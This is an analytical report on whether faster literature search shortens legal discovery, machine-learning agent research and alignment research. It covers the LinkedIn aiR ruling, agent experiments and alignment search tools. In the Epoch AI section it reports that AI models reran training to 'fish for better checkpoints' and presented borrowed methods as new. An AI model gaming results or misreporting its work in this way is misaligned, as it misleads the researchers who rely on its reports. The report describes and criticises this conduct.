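In January 2026, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* reported that no court had yet approved the use of generative AI to decide which documents are relevant, and predicted that large companies would remain cautious. Less than six months later, a federal court allowed LinkedIn to use it for this purpose.

The case, *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, is an antitrust suit by subscribers who say LinkedIn overcharged them. LinkedIn planned to narrow its files with 25 search strings and run aiR on the remaining 204,444 documents. The tool would make the final decision on relevance, and people would check samples. The plaintiffs asked the court to forbid the search strings, require LinkedIn to run aiR on the complete files of all 19 employees concerned, and make it disclose error rates. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied all three requests on June 30, 2026, according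 to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*. She treated aiR as a form of technology-assisted review, which existing rules allowed.

The order does not bind other courts, and it settles less than some headlines suggested. Nobody in the case objected to the tool making the final decisions, so Beeler did not have to rule on that. Davies, Wenzel and Guruli (2026) point out in *Old Rules, New Tools* that the plaintiffs also did not argue that the search strings were bad. Beeler told the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days.

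The search strings strongly affect recall because, as in a systematic review, screening can't recover documents the search missed. If the strings capture 60% of the relevant documents and aiR finds 88% of those, LinkedIn hands over about 53% of the relevant documents. The plaintiffs can't check this, because only LinkedIn has the files, and under the order they must first point to a specific gap in what they received. The Redgrave team's mistaken figure of 100% shows that LinkedIn might not know the true figure either.

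### Does faster review end lawsuits sooner?

Neither Keeling nor Cormack and Grossman examined whether faster review shortens a lawsuit, but official statistics allow a rough estimate. In the year to June 2026, the median time from filing to the end of a civil case was 6.9 months, and the median from filing to trial was 33.7 months (U.S. Courts, *Judicial Caseload Profile*). In the year to September 2025, cases that ended during or after the pretrial stage took a median of 15.9 months (U.S. Courts, *Table C-5*). The team's seven business days are about a third of a month.

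| Civil cases | Median length | Share taken by seven business days | Highest possible cycle speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.9 months | 4.7% | 1.05 |
| Ended during or after pretrial | 15.9 months | 2.0% | 1.02 |
| Reached trial | 33.7 months | 1.0% | 1.01 |

The last column assumes that review takes no time and that everything else in the case has to wait for it. The 18 hours with aiR would still take one lawyer more than two working days, so the real saving in the Redgrave study was at most about five days.

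The first row is the least useful, because many of those cases end before anyone has reviewed many documents. The overall median also changes a lot from year to year. It was 22.5 months in the year to June 2025, when one court in northern Florida was closing a huge number of old cases. Most of them presumably came from the mass litigation over earplugs there, which CPR's *MDL Cases Soar* describes as the largest docket of its kind in history. Even in the fastest court, in southern Florida, the median time to trial in 2025 was 16.4 months (Tata, 2026, *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them*).

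Seven days is also short for a large case, so the LinkedIn suit is a better test. At the Redgrave team's pace, 24 people would need six to eight weeks to read 204,444 documents. The subscribers sued in January 2022, and four and a half years later the two sides were still arguing about search strings. By then, a judge had dismissed one version of the complaint and allowed another, and a proposed settlement had failed. Even if the case had ended right after the reading, the reading would have taken up only about 3% of its length.

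A faster start to discovery might have indirect effects, such as earlier settlements. The best evidence on this predates language models. *Initial Discovery Protocols for Employment Cases Alleging Adverse Action* (Cantone and Lee, 2018) compared 869 employment cases in a pilot project with 873 similar cases outside it. In the pilot, both sides automatically exchanged a standard set of information within 30 days of the defendant's first response. The pilot cases took longer, with a median of 11.5 months compared with 10.2, but they had fewer disputes over discovery. At least one discovery motion was filed in 22% of the pilot cases, compared with 31% of the others.

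The early exchange itself probably did not slow the cases down. Judges chose whether to take part, and almost two-thirds of the pilot cases came from Connecticut. Without that state, the medians were 10.6 and 10.2 months, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But there was no sign that the exchange sped cases up. Cantone and Lee suggest that lawyers still had to plan and carry out other steps, such as questioning witnesses under oath, and that these take up the time whether or not the documents arrive early.

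Faster review mainly saves money. If review is 73% of the cost of producing documents and a tool removes 98% of that, the total cost falls by more than two-thirds, not counting the price of the tool, which is unknown. Lower costs can also lead people to ask for more documents to be reviewed. The plaintiffs in *Schulte* wanted aiR to read everything, and reviewing that much larger collection would have used up some of the saving. Beeler refused, partly because storing and processing several terabytes is expensive whether people or software read the documents.

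### How discovery differs from research

Discovery is an unusually good setting for fast search. The collection is closed, so a random sample can show how much a search missed. Redgrave's sample of 1,000 contained 73 relevant documents, enough for a usable estimate of recall. If a scientific question has 20 relevant papers among millions, a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none of them. Redgrave also had about 3,300 relevant documents in total, which gave a learning system plenty of examples to train on, whereas a researcher starting a project may have two or three.

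The lawyers also know what they are looking for, because the other side has put its request in writing and the review protocol explains how to apply it. Researchers often find out what they need only while reading. For example, the statisticians who learned from GPT-5 about a related paper on optimisation could not have written a protocol that described it, because they did not know the connection existed.

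Lawyers only need to find the documents requested. They don't have to discover anything new or check that nobody has said it before. They decide whether each document is relevant, and Cameron notes that the Redgrave study tested only these decisions, not other tasks such as writing summaries or chronologies. In research, a paper is usually only the starting point for a proof or an experiment.

An hour saved on reading may be more likely to shorten a research project than a legal document review. Lawyers can judge documents one at a time, so a firm in a hurry can divide them among more people. The Redgrave documents would have taken one reviewer more than six months of full-time work, but 24 people took seven days. Law firms had already saved most of the calendar time they could by hiring more reviewers before language models arrived, so the new tools mostly save wages. A researcher can't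 divide up background reading in the same way, because the person who designs the study has to understand what the papers say.

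## Machine learning: research agents with and without access to papers

Machine learning is the established science closest to empirical alignment research. In both fields, a typical experiment changes a model's training or instructions and scores the result on a set of tests. Researchers often modify the same stage of training whether they want to make a model less deceptive or better at programming. Researchers in both fields also post papers online before peer review, so others can find a new method soon after someone writes it up. Experiments often take minutes or hours, whereas the cells in the Robin project needed a week to grow before each drug test.

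With feedback this fast, AI agents can run whole rounds of research by themselves. This makes it possible to compare the same researcher with and without the literature, a comparison that was missing in mathematics and medicine. Companies have begun to publish such tests. The agents with access to papers did better, but by margins that could easily be due to luck.

### How an automated research loop works

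Many of these agents follow a loop from autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The agent edits code, runs a short experiment and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score improved, discards it otherwise, and starts again. Its ideas come from the code it is working on and from what it learned in training.

Sometimes an agent doesn't need to search the literature. *Research driven agents*, from SkyPilot, a company that makes software for running jobs on rented machines, gives two examples. In one, an agent ran about 910 experiments in eight hours and reduced a small language model's prediction error by 2.87%. In the other, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, used a similar agent loop on the company's template software and cut its processing time by 53%. The agent had nothing to look up because the cause of the slowness was visible in the source code.

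In a reading phase, the agent searches papers and other people's software for methods to try before it proposes changes. This makes each round longer, so reading saves time only if it leads to better experiments by giving the agent a better method to start with.

### SkyPilot's test on llama.cpp

In April 2026, SkyPilot gave an agent four cloud machines and told it to speed up llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. The test took about three hours and cost about $29.

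The agent first worked from the code alone and tried four small changes to the arithmetic. Their effects ranged from 2.8% slower to 0.9% faster, all within the noise. Faster arithmetic didn't help because the processor was already reading data from memory almost as fast as the machine allowed. It has to read the whole model, about 0.6 gigabytes, to produce each token (a word or part of a word), so at 49 tokens a second it was reading about 30 gigabytes a second.

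Then the agent read papers and studied competing programs. It began looking for places where the program went over the same data several times, and merged those passes into one. Five of more than 30 experiments made it into the final code, and four of them were such merges.

| Task and processor | Before (tokens per second) | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text, x86 | 41.4 ± 19.2 | 47.6 ± 0.6 | +15.1% |
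| Generating text, ARM | 94.1 ± 19.9 | 98.8 ± 2.6 | +5% |
| Reading the prompt, x86 | 241.2 ± 2.2 | 244.2 ± 1.8 | +1.2% |
| Reading the prompt, ARM | 293.0 ± 2.5 | 298.6 ± 4.3 | +1.9% |

The 15% is very uncertain. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the number after the ± is the standard deviation, which measures how much the runs varied. For text generation on x86, the original program's standard deviation was 46% of its average. SkyPilot advises trusting only results where that percentage is below 2%. Four runs at 50 tokens a second and one that stalled at 7 would give the same average and standard deviation, and in that case the original program would normally be faster than the improved one. The ARM figure is uncertain for the same reason. The gains in reading the prompt are much smaller but more likely to be real.

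SkyPilot warns that other customers' jobs on shared machines can distort the percentages. It is still confident that the program got faster, because both processors showed a speedup, and it thinks merging the steps also made the speed steadier. Another set of runs on machines without other customers' jobs would settle the matter and cost little.

The test also had no proper control. The experiments without reading were the first round of the same run, so the agent had already learned from four failures before it read any papers. In its notes after that round, it had concluded that memory was the limit. An agent that never read any papers might have changed direction too.

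SkyPilot found that other versions of the software were more useful to the agent than papers, and they directly informed two of the five successful changes. For one of these, the agent noticed that llama.cpp already merged two steps on graphics chips but not on ordinary processors. The most ambitious idea from a paper failed because it didn't fit the compressed format in which the program stores the model. So in machine learning a search has to cover code as well as papers.

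### Two agents, one with two million papers

*Paper Lantern improves Autoresearch* (2026) describes a controlled test by Paper Lantern, a company that sells paper search for AI agents. Two identical Claude Code agents each ran 100 five-minute experiments on a very small language model. One could query a database of more than two million computer science papers, while the other had ordinary web search. The test therefore compares specialised search with general search and doesn't show what happens without any literature.

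Both agents tried to lower the model's validation loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The agent with the paper database lowered it by 4.05% and the other by 3.67%. Paper Lantern also trained the best version from each run for two hours. The version from the agent with the database had a 2.1% lower loss than the other after one hour and a 3.2% lower loss after two.

One of the successful ideas was AdaGC, a method from a February 2025 paper that limits sudden changes to each of the model's parameters. The tool recommended it when the agent asked how to keep training stable in its early stages, and it worked on the first try. In total, the agent tried ideas from 25 papers.

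However, Paper Lantern ran each agent only once. Two runs of the same agent can produce different results, since an early choice affects everything after it, and nobody knows whether those results would typically differ by more than 0.4 percentage points. Training the two final versions for longer gives a better comparison of those versions, but there is still only one run per agent.

The write-up is also inconsistent about its main example. Both agents tried halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. According to the main text, the agent without papers failed at this because it didn't know how to adjust the learning rate, while the other agent found a rule for it in a paper. Elsewhere, the write-up lists halving the batch size as the biggest success of the agent without papers.

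Neither company reports how much sooner an agent with papers reaches a given result, so neither test gives a cycle speed-up. A better experiment would run agents with and without papers perhaps 20 times each and record how long each run takes to reach a fixed score. I know of no academic study that has done this for machine-learning agents. The closest equivalent is Anthropic's August 2026 test of automated alignment researchers with the literature review removed.

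### What agents know without searching

A model without a search tool can still draw on the literature, because it absorbed a large part of it in training. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* gives an example from a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Claude Fable sped up training by starting with small images and enlarging them later. This trick is standard in similar contests on a larger image collection, but no public entry in this one had used it. Fable used some form of it in four of five runs.

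A language model can therefore sometimes connect neighbouring fields, as Swanson did by hand. A search tool adds more when the useful method is recent or obscure than when it is old and well known.

The AI company Prime Intellect deliberately removed its agents' internet access. In earlier experiments, the agents had struggled to find new ideas, possibly because they concentrated too much on changes that others had already proposed. Without the internet, they still produced no fundamentally new method, and everything that worked resembled something in the literature. The newer models did well at choosing and running experiments, but the models differed widely at every stage. The experiment doesn't show whether reading had held the earlier agents back, because the models had changed as well.

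### Epoch AI's test with an unseen method

To test whether a model can invent a method rather than remember it, researchers need a method the model has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports such a test by Epoch AI, which used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Two models whose training data predated the SDPO paper had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

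GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after a similar amount of training time, while Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. A more generous comparison puts Sol's figure at 35%, but it doesn't account for how much Sol's method slowed training down. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying older methods it had learned in its own training.

By the time Owen and Bye finished their write-up, newer models were available that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, and it searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. The newer models did better than the first two, but neither fully solved the task.

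This suggests that knowing the literature matters. The best score came from the model that most clearly used the published method, while the two models that had to do without it made almost no progress. But Astra is newer and more capable than Sol, so it might also have scored higher on a method that neither had seen. The test also covers only one invention, which may have been unusually hard or easy to rediscover.

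A fairer comparison keeps the model the same. Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the full text of the SDPO paper, and it still didn't match the paper's result. Giving it the right paper was in effect a perfect literature search. The agent then had to implement the method and get it to work, and a faster search doesn't help with that.

An agent's report also takes time to check. Sol and Fable 5 both repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, which made weak methods look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Both models presented their methods as new and barely acknowledged earlier work, though their reasoning showed that they had used it. Someone who read only the finished reports would have misjudged what was new. DeepMind had a similar problem in mathematics, where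 it needed logs to find out whether Aletheia had reproduced a published proof.

### Economics papers in crowded fields

If agents rely on what others have written, they should do better on topics that many people have written about. In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) tested this on 981 economics papers written by AI agents and 41 written by people. All came from a University of Zurich project in which a language model picks the better paper in each pair. The results give each paper a rating, as in chess.

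Zampa measured how crowded each topic was by comparing the paper's abstract with about 1.67 million other economics abstracts. Software turned each abstract into a vector and found the 100 most similar ones. The crowding score is the average, over those 100 neighbours, of

exp((*s* − 1)/*τ*)

where *s* is the cosine similarity between the two abstracts and *τ* sets how quickly the weight falls as similarity drops. With *τ* = 0.1, a neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.37 to the sum, while one with 0.7 adds only 0.05. A paper scores highly if many others are very close to it. Zampa calculated the score for six values of *τ* to make sure that the choice didn't drive the result.

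AI-written papers on crowded topics had higher ratings, after adjusting for how many comparisons each paper was in and how many of those were against other AI papers. Human papers showed no such pattern. They also had a much higher average rating, 1,743 against 1,263 for the AI papers. On the usual chess scale, a paper with that lead would win about 94% of comparisons.

The judge may simply prefer familiar topics. Zampa replies that such a preference should have shown up for human papers too. This is reasonable, but 41 papers are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and all of them came from top journals, so their quality probably varies less. Crowded topics may also have better public data and more settled methods, which would help an agent regardless of how much it had read. The study doesn't separate what agents looked up from what they remembered, so it can't show that a better search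 tool would help on sparse topics. It still gives some reason to expect agents to be weaker on those topics, which matters because alignment is a small field.

### How well agents find papers

An agent can't use a paper that it fails to find. *AutoResearchBench* (Xiong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find papers, using 1,000 computer science questions and a collection of more than three million papers. Six hundred of the questions describe one particular paper through indirect clues, and the other 400 ask for every paper that meets a list of conditions, about nine on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the first kind, getting 9.39% right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the second, scoring 9.31%.

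These results are much worse than those of the medical search in *MetaSyn*, where the top 200 results contained 91.7% of the right studies, but Xiong and colleagues made their questions hard on purpose. They left out dataset names and main claims, reworded the clues to defeat keyword search, and dropped any question that a simple rephrasing made easy. One clue refers to "a reference shape whose sides are each exactly one standard unit long". Researchers rarely search like that, although a mathematician looking for an old remark written in unfamiliar vocabulary does something similar.

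In 60 of the 600 single-paper questions, no matching paper exists and the right answer is to return nothing. A program that always returned nothing would therefore score 10%, slightly more than the best model. OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial product, did better than any of the models in the standard setup, with 11 right answers on a random sample of 50 questions, or 22%. Xiong and colleagues published these results in April 2026, and today's models would probably score higher.

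The 9.31% is not recall. It is the overlap between the agent's list and the correct one, the same measure that Cormack and Grossman used for pairs of legal reviewers, so irrelevant papers lower it as well as missing ones. For a single question with precision *P* and recall *R*,

score = 1 / (1/*P* + 1/*R* − 1)

If precision and recall are equal, a score of 9.31% means both are about 17%, so the agent finds one or two of nine papers. A recall of 50% would give the same score if precision were about 10%. These figures are rough because the published score is an average over many questions.

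The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 stopped after fewer than four rounds on average, too early to find everything. Claude Opus 4.6 continued for 27 rounds but kept many papers that didn't meet the conditions. Running the same model up to 16 times and choosing its best list raised the top score only to 12.7%. Xiong and colleagues conclude that repeated runs tend to miss the same papers. This is plausible, but they scored the best single list instead of combining the lists, so the score left out papers found only in other runs.

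Averaged over four models, accuracy on the single-paper questions rose from 3.97% with open-web search to 5.42% with a search tool that covered the papers' full text. Letting the models reason for longer didn't reliably help.

Low recall is a much bigger problem for an agent checking novelty than for one looking for a better method, where one good paper may be enough, as AdaGC was. If there is a 50% chance that somebody has already published a result, a search with 17% recall that finds nothing lowers that chance only to 45%.

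## Alignment: searching papers, forum posts and comments

A search of papers and code covers most of what machine-learning researchers have written. Alignment researchers also publish on forums, where some of the field's most influential work first appeared, so a search for earlier work has to cover posts and comments too. Since 2022, people have built several tools that search this material. Some users find them helpful, but nobody has measured how much time they save.

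### Where alignment research appears

Researchers usually post academic papers on alignment to arXiv, a free archive that does not require peer review. AI companies also publish on their own sites. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) notes that OpenAI's system cards, the documents that accompany its new models, run to 60 pages and now contain much of the safety work the company publishes. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, publishes long web articles on the site Transformer Circuits.

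Most of the forum literature is on three sites. LessWrong hosts discussions about reasoning and AI. The Alignment Forum is a smaller site for alignment researchers, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. The EA Forum is for the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and AI is one of its main topics. Posts range from a few paragraphs of speculation to work that could have been a journal article. Readers vote on posts and comments, and each one gets a score called karma. Objections and corrections often appear only in the comments.

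Several people also publish newsletters or lists of links to recent work. Arb Research used four of these lists as sources, along with a year of Twitter, but left out private Google documents and Discord chats, which no public search tool can find either.

### How much there is

An early attempt to collect this literature came from Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022), in *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*. Software turned the title and abstract of each article into a vector of 768 numbers and sorted the vectors into five groups of similar articles. Kirchner and colleagues then skimmed the articles and named the groups:

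- **Agent alignment** concerns systems that act in an environment.
- **Tool alignment** concerns systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models.
- **Value alignment** is about working out what people want.
- **AI governance** covers politics, economics and ethics.
- **Alignment foundations** tries to clarify the basic concepts, and overlaps heavily with what researchers now call agent foundations.

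The foundations group contained most of the field's seminal work. Most of it was on the Alignment Forum, a few people had written a large share of it, and it had little connection to the applied groups. In 2022, anyone who searched only for papers would have missed much of the work the field started from.

The first version of the collection also wrongly showed alignment papers on arXiv becoming rarer after 2020, because Kirchner and colleagues had started from bibliographies that nobody had updated since about that year. To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier to distinguish alignment articles from the non-alignment articles cited in them, and used it to score every paper in arXiv's AI category. When they added the papers that scored above 75%, the collection showed a rapid rise instead. The new papers also filled some of the gap between foundations and agent alignment, so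 the foundations work had looked so isolated partly because the collection was incomplete.

The literature is much larger now. Arb Research's review of the year to November 2025 started with about 3,300 candidate links and kept around 800, compared with 300 in its 2024 review and 200 in 2023. But Arb estimates that the field grows only about 20% a year, which would have raised 300 links to 360. Most of the other 440 must come from searching harder and covering more topics, so even people who survey the field every year had been leaving out a lot of it.

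The mix of papers and posts depends on the topic. Most of the ten outputs the review lists under agent foundations are forum posts, while most of the 57 it lists under attempts to make models misbehave are papers. A tool that covers only papers will therefore serve some alignment researchers well and others badly.

### Why ordinary search misses posts

Many academics search with Google Scholar, which indexes only some forum posts. According to *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*, citations also count heavily in Google Scholar's ranking, so an indexed post that no paper cites will appear far down the results.

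Posts also cite little themselves. Academic papers normally have a section on related work, but a researcher recalls in *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* (2026) that research posts on LessWrong in 2022 had very short ones or none. Neel Nanda's post on reverse-engineering a small model that does modular arithmetic had none. John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to learn the same concepts, cited physics and statistics but not similar work in machine learning. A search agent that follows citations can't get from such posts to the related work they leave out.

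The terminology is also inconsistent. Arb Research had to search arXiv for "steerability" as well as "AI alignment" and "AI safety", because some academics use that term instead. Its list includes a safety case based on "Corrigibility as a Singular Target" (CAST) and a post titled "Serious Flaws in CAST". A title search for the full name would find the safety case but miss the criticism. "Alignment" itself can mean making today's models behave well or making a future superintelligence safe, and a method for one may not help with the other.

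Putting posts on arXiv would make them easier to find. Sometimes that takes little more than making a PDF, but one author logged 89 hours turning a post into a paper and estimated the total at nearly 150. Much of that time went into adding text, figures and citations, which the author thought worthwhile. Still, few people will spend that much time making a post easier to find, so search tools have to work with posts as they are.

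### A database of papers that Claude read

In 2026, a former quantitative trader who was new to AI safety built a database of papers with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The idea was to shorten each paper so much that an AI with a specific problem could look through all of them and decide which ones to read. Building it took four steps:

1. Claude looked for as many AI safety papers as it could find, and for existing lists of them. This produced about 350 papers.
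2. The builder collected every paper that cited at least three of those 350, which came to about 8,000.
3. Claude selected the papers that it was confident were about AI safety, about 3,000, and read them.
4. For each paper, Claude wrote a summary, added tags and recorded details such as the authors and year.

The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, and anyone can submit one that is missing.

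A model can read every summary and judge it against the actual problem, which search by meaning does not do. If the summaries average 100 words, all 4,000 come to 400,000 words, which a current model can read in one or a few passes. It will still miss anything the summaries leave out, probably including a passing remark like the one that answered Erdős problem 1043.

The builder says the database underrepresents blog posts and anything else without an arXiv version, leans towards topics close to the first 350 papers, and is probably missing papers from 2020 and 2021.

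The rule of three citations also tends to miss older work, because it finds papers that cite the first 350 but not papers that the 350 cite. A theory paper with ten references, most of them to forum posts, will rarely cite three of the 350. A paper from economics or control theory that happens to solve an alignment problem may not cite any of them. Similarly, the 1984 paper that settled Erdős problem 515 never mentioned Erdős. Papers from other fields may be the most valuable to find, because alignment researchers are unlikely to come across them otherwise.

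Readers quickly pointed out more omissions. One said there were many very good LessWrong posts and asked whether the database included any. The builder replied that Claude's first search had found a couple, which was clearly not enough, and that there was no obvious systematic way to find the rest. The builder has since started work on adding posts and comments.

A reader who used to work on the interpretability team behind Transformer Circuits asked about that site and Distill, an online journal. Most of the Transformer Circuits articles were already in the database, but the reader had overlooked them because their arXiv versions had almost no citations, presumably because people cite the web pages instead. Two Transformer Circuits articles and everything from Distill were missing. The reader added that the team's monthly updates were also valuable, and that the web pages contain many results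 that the arXiv versions leave out.

The builder found the database "quite helpful" for starting a new project. It made datasets easier to find, since many are hidden in little-known papers. The builder used some of them in a project on removing Chinese government bias from a language model. But the builder also thinks that most of the 4,000 papers do little to make AI safer, and that their number makes the good ones harder to find. Claude scored each paper for novelty and applicability, which might have helped, but the builder advises against trusting the scores much.

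### The Alignment Research Dataset and its chatbot

Kirchner and colleagues' collection grew into the Alignment Research Dataset, which contains books, papers and forum posts. The public copy, StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, has between 10,000 and 100,000 items and is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models.

Its main weakness is upkeep. In August 2024, the newest data in the public copy was about nine months old. In 2026, one of its maintainers said that it was out of date and that they were the main bottleneck, with two other projects to finish first. The software that gathers the texts is in better shape, but it doesn't collect comments yet.

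In December 2023, a team released a chatbot that answers questions from this dataset and cites the passages it used. The team called it a very early prototype and warned that it could be wrong even when it gave references. It was meant partly for newcomers, and offered three levels of difficulty and pop-up definitions of jargon.

The chatbot's sources include forum posts only if they seem relevant and have a minimum karma score. This filter removes many weak posts, but it may also remove an obscure post with the right answer. Without comments among its sources, the chatbot can also cite a post for a claim that a commenter refuted.

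### Scry

Scry, built by a developer who posts as Xyra, covers much more. The user asks a question in ordinary language, and an AI agent such as Claude Code translates it into queries to a large database (*Announcing Scry*, 2025). The queries can filter by exact properties, such as date, author or karma, and rank results by meaning.

Users can also add and subtract meanings. Xyra's example is a search for writing about the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism. The search should exclude writing with a guilty tone but allow writing that mentions guilt:

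FTX controversy − (guilty tone − guilt as a topic)

Each term is a vector. The subtraction in brackets should leave mostly the tone, and removing that from the first vector shifts the search away from guilty-sounding posts. An alignment researcher could try the same method to remove one group's jargon from a search for an idea, and so find the idea in other people's words. This might help with the unstable vocabulary, though nobody has tested how well it works.

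Xyra reported that when Scry launched, only 30% of its posts (1.4 million of 4.6 million) and 41% of its comments (15.6 million of 38 million) had the vectors needed to search by meaning. These figures include large sites such as Hacker News, so the share for the alignment forums may have been higher or lower. According to *Show EA* (2026), the collection had grown by September 2026 to 500 terabytes of text and 10 billion vectors, and included 90 million full-text academic papers and most forums, blogs and comments from the technology world.

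Scry can also run a query several times a day and email the user when the results change, as *Show LW* describes. A researcher halfway through a project could use this to find out if somebody else publishes the same result.

In *SOTA public research database search tool*, Xyra argues that failing to find something can be more valuable than finding it, because Scry can search its whole collection exhaustively. This holds for exact words, since a query can establish that no text in the database contains a certain phrase. But it can't establish that nobody has had the same idea under another name, which is usually what matters for a novelty check in alignment.

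Tools made for academics may exclude forums by design. In *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?*, Himmelreich and Meyer present PhilLit, which uses Claude to write literature reviews for philosophers for $9 to $13 each. It searches only academic databases and checks every bibliographic detail against them. They criticize ordinary chatbots partly for sometimes citing obscure Reddit posts. Excluding forums is sensible in philosophy, where the serious literature is in books and journals. Someone working on agent foundations could use PhilLit to find academic decision theory, but would need another tool for most of the field's own work.

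| Tool | Papers | Forum posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database that Claude read | Close to 4,000, mostly from arXiv | A couple | No |
| Chatbot on the Alignment Research Dataset | A selection | Above a minimum karma | No |
| Scry, September 2026 | 90 million | Yes | Yes |
| PhilLit | Several academic databases | No | No |

### Mistakes that insiders caught

A reader of *Announcing Scry* wondered how well the EA Forum represents the views of the whole movement, so Xyra asked Scry. Part of the answer was that 99% of tagged posts, weighted by karma, were about AI. Another reader doubted this because none of the four most popular posts of all time is about AI. Two are about FTX, one is about earning money to donate, and one is about health. Xyra agreed and corrected the answer, explaining that the data was fine and the model, Claude Opus 4.5, had made the mistake. A more complete database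 would therefore not have prevented the error.

A second mistake in the same discussion arose because the forum records who posted something, which isn't always who wrote it. A user asked for the researchers whose writing was closest to a post by the philosopher Toby Ord, then asked the people listed whether the list was accurate. One of them replied that they had only posted a link to the paper in question and hadn't written it.

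Arb Research had a similar problem, even though it gave language models only one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. It also asked ten friends to review the draft and about 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. After publication, someone from the research company AE Studio pointed out that three titles listed as the company's work didn't exist, although the links led to real papers. A critique of that work was entirely made up, and its web address was an obvious placeholder.

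People caught all three mistakes because they knew the forum well or their own work was involved. A newcomer to the field would probably have believed the answers, and newcomers have the most to gain from a fast search.

Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. Arb Research found that automated collection "miss[es] lots of things" and that the model it used to filter links left systematic gaps. Its team ended up reclassifying the filtered links by hand. It also tried using software to group the papers into research agendas, but the results weren't very good. Its review is probably the most careful published search of this literature, and it still took a lot of human reading.

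### "Google Search Plus Plus"

The most specific testimony comes from agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of agency, decision-making and related concepts. In March 2026, a LessWrong user asked whether models were useful for this work, in a post titled *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. One person replied that "David" tries to hand something to a language model at least once a day on average. That person is probably John Wentworth, since David is David Lorell and the two often publish together.

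According to the reply, the models work best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts relevant to a problem. Occasionally they can combine a few such facts into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof, and they often write useful code in the same way. For anything new they were "almost always useless", producing sentences that sounded relevant but made no sense.

Later in 2026, someone asked whether the newer models Fable and Sol had changed this. A commenter who may have been Wentworth answered that Claude Code had dramatically sped up their programming even before Fable, but that the models were otherwise still mostly Google Search Plus Plus. Another reply was that it was too early to judge the new models, though they were clearly better at what earlier ones already did fairly well.

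This supports the view that literature retrieval is a large part of what language models contribute to theoretical alignment work, but the evidence comes from one small team. The team doesn't say whether the models searched for the facts or remembered them from training, or whether the facts came from alignment research or ordinary mathematics. If they came from mathematics, as the lemma that GPT-5 gave Gowers did, a better index of LessWrong would not have helped.

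The negative half of the testimony may already be out of date, so it would be worth asking the team again. By October 2026, an OpenAI model was proving hundreds of new mathematical results. Those results answered precisely stated questions, whereas much of the work in agent foundations is finding the right question or definition, so the progress may not carry over.

Other alignment researchers may get more out of general-purpose models. In 2024, someone argued that these models don't help alignment experts much because the field is so specialised and there is little relevant training data. Another person replied that this was plausible for conceptual work, but that many safety researchers spend much of their time on fairly normal machine learning or mathematics. Evidence from those fields applies more directly to these researchers.

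A faster search also doesn't help people who can't make good use of what they find. *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* is by a researcher who had pushed for such sections since 2022, partly to make people read earlier work, but now doubts that this succeeds. Many related-work sections seriously misrepresent the papers they cite, or suggest that the author has read only the abstract, and language models let people write them with even less reading. In this researcher's experience, junior researchers often know that the literature matters but haven't learned how to read a paper quickly or check that they have understood it, and a search tool doesn't teach these skills.

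### Has alignment work repeated earlier work?

Many people in the field believe so. In a 2022 draft, the same researcher wrote that missing citations on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum led to "reinventing the wheel", as several people spent time deriving the same results. Another researcher, who writes for both forums and journals, warned that peer reviewers would quickly reject some forum work for repeating studies its authors had never heard of. A critic of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, argued that its methods keep failing in ways that earlier research on explainable machine learning had described.

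These are general complaints, though. The examples in the related-work post show that authors failed to cite similar work, but not that they repeated a result. Nobody seems to have published an alignment case like the Erdős problems, with a named result, an earlier publication of it, and some idea of how much work the second author could have saved. Such cases may well exist. In mathematics, people found them because Bloom's website listed exact questions that others could check against old papers, and alignment has no comparable list.

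Some evidence also suggests that alignment researchers don't often duplicate earlier work. The person who campaigned for related-work sections in 2022 thinks that academic literature rarely contains exactly the answer an alignment researcher needs, but more often supplies useful ideas. They also think that critics who dismissed safety work as "already done in 1985" were generally wrong. If so, better search would mainly give alignment researchers a better starting point, and would less often show that a whole project was unnecessary.

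The clearest duplicated effort on record is among the people building the search tools. A reader asked the builder of the Claude database whether Claude's first search had found the Alignment Research Dataset, which had existed for about four years. The builder later began using the dataset's code to add forum posts. Another reader, who had been considering a similar project, asked to reuse the list of papers. When Xyra announced Scry on LessWrong, someone replied that they had been working on something similar and suggested merging their efforts. Another tool, the *EA Forum MCP Server*, lets AI assistants search that forum. The tools differ enough that none of the work was entirely wasted, but several people apparently collected many of the same texts separately.

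### No measurement of time saved

None of the people who built these tools reports how many hours the tools save, and no study has timed alignment researchers with and without them. Himmelreich and Meyer plan two studies in which they will ask philosophers how accurate, complete and useful PhilLit's reviews are, but not how long the work takes.

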